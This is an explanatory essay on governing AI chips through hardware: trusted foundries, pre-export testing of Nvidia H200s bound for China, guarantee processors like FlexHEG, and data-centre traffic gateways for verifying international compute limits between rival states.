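In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a U.S.-based company with foreign owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks, approved the sale, and it was completed in July 2015. According to the opening remarks at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the subject, many members doubted that the Department of Defense could maintain its superiority in advanced chips. Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office told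 Congress that there was no near-term alternative to IBM's foundry services. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies warned that the department had no plan for losing them.

The department kept working with the same business under its new owner. But Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the department still relied on a single fab that could make nothing more advanced than 32-nanometre chips. By 2017, leading foundries were making 10-nanometre chips. GlobalFoundries later offered secure production at 14 nanometres, but it put its 7-nanometre process on hold in 2018. Semiconductor Engineering reported that no other foundry offered a similar service.

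The contract evidently gave the department no control over whether GlobalFoundries invested in the next generation. Even if every employee at a fab has a security clearance, the government may still be unable to get the chips it wants there.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2024 that neither the department nor its suppliers could afford to maintain their own facilities for designing and making the most advanced chips. Leading chip companies did not seek defence orders, and some avoided them.

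GlobalFoundries now has accredited plants in New York and Vermont. Its latest U.S. government contract is worth $3.1 billion and is its third consecutive ten-year contract, counting IBM's, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. That averages $310 million a year if the government spends all of it. The whole contract is a little over 1% of the $265 billion that TSMC has pledged to spend on American chipmaking.

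### From trusted factories to evidence

The department has also tried to rely less on cleared factories. Merritt reported in 2017 that it was working on technologies that would let it use any foundry for classified chips, and that it hoped to have access to several advanced fabs by 2019.

One result is a programme called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, which aims to measure how far a chip can be trusted, based on evidence about its design and production. This evidence might include test results, signed records of changes to the layout, and comparisons between sampled chips and their design files. This approach suits AI chips better than accreditation does, because TSMC could keep making them in its ordinary fabs. It still needs the foundry and the designer to hand over records, and someone who can interpret them.

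Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that a panel of 27 experts reviewed this work for the Defense Department. The panel listed Trusted Foundry among three main strategies and did not recommend replacing it. It described the programme as an addition to GlobalFoundries' commercial production that protects classified information from disclosure. A governance feature mainly needs proof that the chip matches its design, which is a different task from keeping the design secret. A year later, the National Academies found that the department was running both programmes but still had no comprehensive approach.

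The government has also funded Intel to make advanced chips for defence in the United States, under an award called Secure Enclave (unrelated to Apple's security processor of the same name). This could reduce the Defense Department's dependence on GlobalFoundries, but it would not give the government a presence in the TSMC fabs that make Nvidia's GPUs.

### Testing chips before they go to China

The newest form of control applies to finished chips. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case decisions for exporters who meet certain conditions, including independent testing.

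The chip must fall below two limits. One is for "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840

This is below the limit of 21,000. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and the H200 has about 4,800.

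Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's licence application. It must check their processing performance, memory speed, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. It can test a representative sample, which it must choose itself.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the tests there. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. Apart from its testing fee, it may not have a financial interest in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale. The exporter chooses the laboratory, which could give it a reason to be lenient, but BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

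The more favourable policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licences for direct shipments from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States to sell them to Chinese customers. The rule puts no duty on TSMC. Even the condition on foundry capacity applies to the exporter, who must certify that production for China won't take capacity away from American customers.

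This detour may also have a financial purpose. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the Constitution restricts taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing. President Trump set a 25% tariff the day after BIS issued the rule. On a chip valued at $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500, probably far more than the cost of testing it.

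The rule has no end date, and companies were apparently still using it in August 2026, when *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number of chips had arrived. BIS could change the rule without notice or public comment.

Few chips have gone through the process. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). There seems to be no public account of a laboratory rejecting a shipment, and there is some reason to doubt how strictly BIS would respond if one did. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

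### Whether the tests could detect a governance feature

The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the rule that testing would verify a chip's "performance and security". The rule lists several measures of performance but no test of security, and it does not mention location verification, so an H200 could pass without being able to answer a location challenge.

The tests would be better at detecting a missing limit on link speed. Suppose Nvidia sold a chip with slowed links, like the A800, and staff at the test site forgot to set the fuses on one batch. The laboratory would find the links running at full speed and fail the shipment. If the limit were in firmware, the chip could pass in the United States and then run faster in China after an update. So the laboratory would have to find out how the designer had imposed the limit as well as measure its effect.

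BIS might be able to add a location check without rewriting the rule. The laboratory has to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the licence application, and the rule lists measures of performance only as examples. If BIS required applicants to describe a location feature, the laboratory would have to confirm that the chips had it. The laboratory could do this by sending each chip a challenge, as a landmark server does.

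The test would not damage the chip, so testers would not need to rely on a sample. CNAS estimates that Nvidia has sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. The rule caps sales to China at half the American total, or about 850,000 chips. Testing all of them at one minute each would take about 14,200 hours, so seven machines running 40 hours a week could finish in a year.

A correct reply would show that the feature worked when tested, but it could not rule out a copied key or an altered circuit. The laboratory would need the design files to look for altered circuits, and the rule does not give it access to them.

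Testing before export also can't show where a chip goes afterwards. James reports that each Chinese buyer's US licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Checking this would take inspections or a working location feature. CNAS recommends that BIS require location verification to help detect diversion, and considers the rule's present safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

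### What each kind of supervision bought

| | Fabrication (Trusted Foundry) | Provisioning (Clipper) | Final testing (H200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the government binds | Suppliers, through contracts and accreditation | The contractor that programs the chips | The exporter, through its licence |
| What someone checks | Staff, premises and processes | The loading of every chip's keys | The performance of a sample from each shipment |
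| What it makes harder | Tampering by outsiders or uncleared staff | Leaving a key unrecorded or secretly copying it | Exporting a chip more powerful than the licence allows |
| What it can miss | Design flaws and a dishonest cleared employee | Design flaws and altered circuits | Copied keys, altered circuits and later firmware |
| Main cost | Up to $3.1 billion over ten years, and older technology | About $14 million to set up and $16 million a year, including key storage | Laboratory fees and shipping through the United States, plus the tariff |

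Supervised provisioning looks like the best value for a location check, which depends on nobody else having the chip's key. Clipper's single machine programmed about 120 chips an hour. At that rate, programming a million GPUs would take about 8,300 machine-hours, which four machines could complete in a year of 40-hour weeks. Even if each GPU took ten times as long, 40 machines would be enough.

Spread over a million GPUs, Clipper's running costs of $16 million a year would be $16 per GPU, or perhaps $35 after inflation, which is less than 0.1% of the price of a $55,000 Blackwell GPU. A location check could cost less to supervise, because the government would not need to store private keys. Officers would only have to make sure that each chip generated its own key pair and that the public key went into a registry.

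The harder problem is where to do it. The United States could make every exporter bring its chips to America, as it does with H200s for China, but a GPU that TSMC had packaged in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia would have to cross the Pacific twice. If Taiwan agreed, officers could instead work at the packaging plant. As more packaging moves to Arizona, they could supervise it there without the extra trip.

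Supervising fabrication would be much harder. The closest equivalent to Trusted Foundry for AI chips would be to accredit TSMC's plants in Arizona. Foreign ownership need not rule this out, since GlobalFoundries had foreign owners when it took over IBM's role. But the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and TSMC relies partly on engineers from Taiwan. The government would have to replace some of them, restrict their access or accept a weaker standard.

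Using the accredited fabs for a small part of the system would be more practical. GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process can't produce a competitive AI chip, but it could probably make the separate "guarantee processor" that some researchers have proposed. Cleared staff could make and test that processor, and officers could watch its keys being loaded. The government would then have good reason to trust the processor's signatures, though not the GPU.

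## Chips that rival states must both trust

In July 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, had a back door. According to TRT World, the regulator asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia denied it. Less than a week later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote publicly that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning.

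Reber may well be right, but China has no way to check. Nvidia answers to US law and holds the keys that sign its firmware, and TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, which relies on American military support. A US law that bound Nvidia more tightly would only give China more reason to worry. The United States, likewise, would not trust a Chinese data centre's own reports of what its chips were doing. If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI development, they would need evidence of compliance that both trusted.

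### A second chip that reports on the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device, usually called FlexHEG, that could supply this evidence. A sealed enclosure holds an ordinary AI chip, its memory and the separate "guarantee processor". All data passing between the AI chip and the outside world must go through the guarantee processor.

Suppose a laboratory has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. To keep the numbers simple, it trains one on only three devices:

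1. Device A's chip does 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its guarantee processor signs a "receipt" that records this total and identifies the result.
2. Device A sends the result and the receipt to device B. B's processor checks the signature, and its chip does another 3 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. Device C does the same and adds 1 × 10²⁴.
4. C's processor adds up the receipts, gets 6 × 10²⁴, and signs a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

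The inspector sees only the final statement, not the model, the training data or the exact total. The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. They also have to detect computation done elsewhere and brought in disguised as training data, which is an open problem.

The enclosure has sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's private keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. These circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them over a network. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that visible signs of tampering are enough if the device only has to report past use. A binding promise about future use requires the device to disable the chip when it detects tampering, because the owner could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep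 using the chip.

The processor's firmware can contain rules about what the chip may do, and whoever signs the updates can change those rules. The signer could be the owner alone or a group of states. The chip could also require a new update every three months and stop working without one. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Alternatively, the chip could fall back to a simple, restrictive set of rules when an update expired.

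A version without any enforced rules would be easier for China to accept. The owner could use the chip freely but would have to provide evidence or explain why it had none. The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed permanent rules that would prevent any future update from adding a back door. He and his coauthors now think this is probably infeasible in early versions, because the firmware would need a precise definition of a back door.

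### What moves to the added device

Any data leaked by a hidden circuit in the GPU would have to get past the guarantee processor, which can encrypt everything that leaves. Petrie and Aarne claim that their most robust design, which connects this processor directly to the chip's data path, does not require anyone to trust the chip's internal operation.

This argument is more convincing for reports about the chip's use than for the chip's reliability. A Trojan that stopped the GPU after a certain number of clock cycles would need no outside signal, so the processor could not block it.

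Both states would now have to trust the guarantee processor's design, manufacture, keys and updates, as well as the enclosure. That should be easier than trusting the GPU, because the processor can be much simpler and its design can be public. But the processor has access to everything that enters or leaves the GPU, so a back door in it could do more damage than one in the GPU's own root of trust.

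If the guarantee processor and the GPU are on the same piece of silicon, one set of masks prints both and a smuggler can't easily separate them. That design requires Nvidia's help and makes independent audits harder. A third party could instead replace an existing server's network card with a guarantee processor, but someone might divert the GPUs before it was fitted or disconnect it afterwards.

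States that could not agree on a single processor could use two. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc design and make one to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A false report would get through only if both processors produced the same false output. As an example, they give an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%, which on a $55,000 GPU would be an increase from $2,750 to $5,500.

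The lock creates a new problem for China, because an American processor with a Trojan could stop every Chinese GPU it was paired with by giving a wrong answer on command. Recording the mismatch and letting the GPU keep running would be safer, but the reports would then be in doubt until someone found the cause.

The two sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs, or having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips. Having each bloc make the other's guarantee processors would not be suitable, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the processors it made and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

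### Four sources of mutual confidence

| Method | What the inspecting state needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared design files | The full design and the reasons for it | Back doors in the design | Changes made during manufacture |
| Inspected fabrication | People and cameras at the fab and test site | Swapped masks, unrecorded chips, mishandled keys | Back doors in the design |
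| Random destructive checks | Finished chips and an accurate layout | Circuit changes that affect many chips | Changes to a few chips, or ones the microscope can't show |
| Monitoring from outside | Access to the data centre | Undeclared work, even if the chip's own reports are false | Data centres that nobody has declared |

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough to share. Companies build them to withstand weaker attackers, rush them to market and often tie them closely to other proprietary circuits. An open design would be better but could still contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. To guard against this, each side would have to justify every design choice to the other. A very suspicious state might accept only a new design that the two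 sides had developed together.

One proposal for fabrication is to have cameras and one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. Staff would be checked for links to intelligence agencies. Some machines might be unable to make anything but the approved design without permission from an international body. Independent organisations would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to test sites at random. Buyers would also receive randomly chosen devices, so that a saboteur could not arrange to buy an altered batch.

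Inspectors would also pick about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing. If 1,000 devices had been altered, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. They would test the self-destruct mechanism and take detailed images of some of the chips. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of these measures would make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found no single technique that gives enough protection, so they likewise recommend several layers of checks in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

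### Watching the data centre instead

The fourth method does not require the AI chip to report on itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, for example, limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection that is fast enough to carry text for users and too slow for the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment, but not the code.

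*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that monitors all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. For each group of packets, the gateway calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later choose hashes at random and have the operator prove, in a secure facility, that the data match them and that the declared work produces the same results.

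If China were the operator and the United States the inspector, China would worry that the gateway was sending the inspector more than hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, would give China a copy of everything the inspector receives. Other splitters would let the United States check China's parts of the gateway. Each side could rely on its own equipment without having to trust any single processor made by the other.

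The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites parts of each packet that the operator could use for this, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing. Some messages could still get out in the AI model's answers, because small variations in arithmetic make it hard to reproduce an answer exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

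200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly reproducible could close most of this gap, and they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

The gateway does little to address China's fear of a kill switch. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to block secret messages entering the data centre, since users can type anything. A shutdown command hidden in an ordinary question might therefore disable a GPU that has a back door. The gateway also can't detect work whose results never leave the building, so the researchers suggest further taps on the links between chips.

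### One batch, two inspectors

Suppose the United States lets a Chinese company buy 100,000 H200s for a data centre near Shanghai, on condition that it trains no model with more than 10²⁵ operations. China wants to know that the chips won't spy on it, and the United States wants to know that the company is obeying the limit.

With eight GPUs in each server, the company needs 12,500 servers. China and the United States each make 13,000 guarantee processors to a shared public design. Every server gets one from each country, and each country takes apart the other's remaining 500 to inspect them.

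They choose the samples together, using a method that Cankaya and colleagues suggest for generating random numbers. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, so neither can change its number later. Then both reveal their numbers and add them. If the American number is 9,214 and the Chinese number is 7,530, the sum is 16,744. Subtracting 13,000 gives 3,744, so they inspect processor 3,744 from each country. The choice is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

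Both sides have the layout, so neither needs to enter the other's fab for this check. If a 40-nanometre process is fast enough for the processors, the inspectors can use methods like those used to find all six swapped cells on Moos's 40-nanometre chip.

The GPUs themselves would be harder to check. Chinese inspectors could pick 100 finished H200s at random, but they would need Nvidia's layout to compare them with. Nvidia would not want to hand over its most valuable design, and the US government would probably forbid it. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. A laboratory that both governments accepted could hold the layout, compare it with images of the chips and report only the mismatches. Otherwise China would have to rely on the guarantee processors to limit what any back door in the GPUs could do, and accept the risk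 that a GPU might stop working.

Technicians from both countries then seal the servers and install the gateway. In a 30-day month the GPUs have 72 million hours of working time. If the operator can prove how it used 70 million of them, 2 million are unexplained. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, those hours could provide

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below the limit for one month, but the same gap in a second month would bring the total to 1.44 × 10²⁵, enough for a forbidden model. The inspectors therefore have to add up unexplained time across months, and the operator has to keep the total very small.

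### Readiness and open problems

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building guarantee processors into all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if Nvidia and its competitors had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, older chips would have remained useful at the frontier until sometime between late 2028 and early 2033.

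Fitting devices to existing chips should be faster. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be designed and tested in under two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The states would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but nobody has tested the full design.

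Progress seems slower than the optimistic estimates require. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* gives late 2026 as the expected release date for its first hardware design profile, with support for proof-of-concept systems to follow. Ansari points out that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. He worries that chipmaking may become less concentrated before these mechanisms are ready, which would make it harder to put them in every chip.

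Besides checking scanned chips against the designer's code and getting vetted open security designs into leading AI chips, Baker and colleagues list these unsolved problems:

- designing and making suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures;
- proving from the traffic between chips that they did only the declared work;
- building small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure.

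They are still fairly optimistic, because they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified and the methods can back each other up. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage could start without new hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a simple model of whether states would keep an agreement. They would do so if cheating gave them at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, an uncontrolled race had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and victory was worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth

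0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

about the same as the 1 from keeping the agreement. Fast detection helps by reducing the cheater's chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the numbers, though, and a government that thought catastrophe unlikely or valued victory more highly would have a reason to cheat.

Even if the hardware worked perfectly, a guarantee processor couldn't distinguish someone looking for software flaws to fix from someone looking for flaws to exploit. According to the proposal, states that trust each other enough could also manage with simpler methods, such as inspections, and might not need FlexHEG.

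### What inspectors need from a fab

States can review a design from files and check finished chips from samples. They need access to the data centre to monitor its use or look for broken seals. Inspectors need to enter the fab only if they want to watch the masks, machines and staff, or to make sure it isn't producing undeclared chips.

The need to count chips is probably the stronger reason to inspect fabs, because neither a guarantee processor nor a gateway can detect other chips in a secret data centre. When a commenter raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, the author agreed that chip tracking was an important problem but said the solutions were more political than technical. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of AI chips, data centres, fabs and some chipmaking machines, with random inspections of each.

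Inspection could replace ownership for all these purposes. China would trust the chips less if the United States owned the fab that made them, but both countries could have the same right to inspect it. The main weakness is that the host government could expel the inspectors. The chips they had already checked would still be useful, but nobody could vouch for later ones.

A plant that made guarantee processors on an older process could admit foreign inspectors most easily, since it would have fewer secrets to protect. TSMC's most advanced fabs contain knowledge that the United States is trying to keep from China, so Chinese inspectors there might be limited to counting the wafers that go in and the chips that come out. American inspectors would need the same access to SMIC, so China would have to let them count the chips SMIC makes for Huawei.
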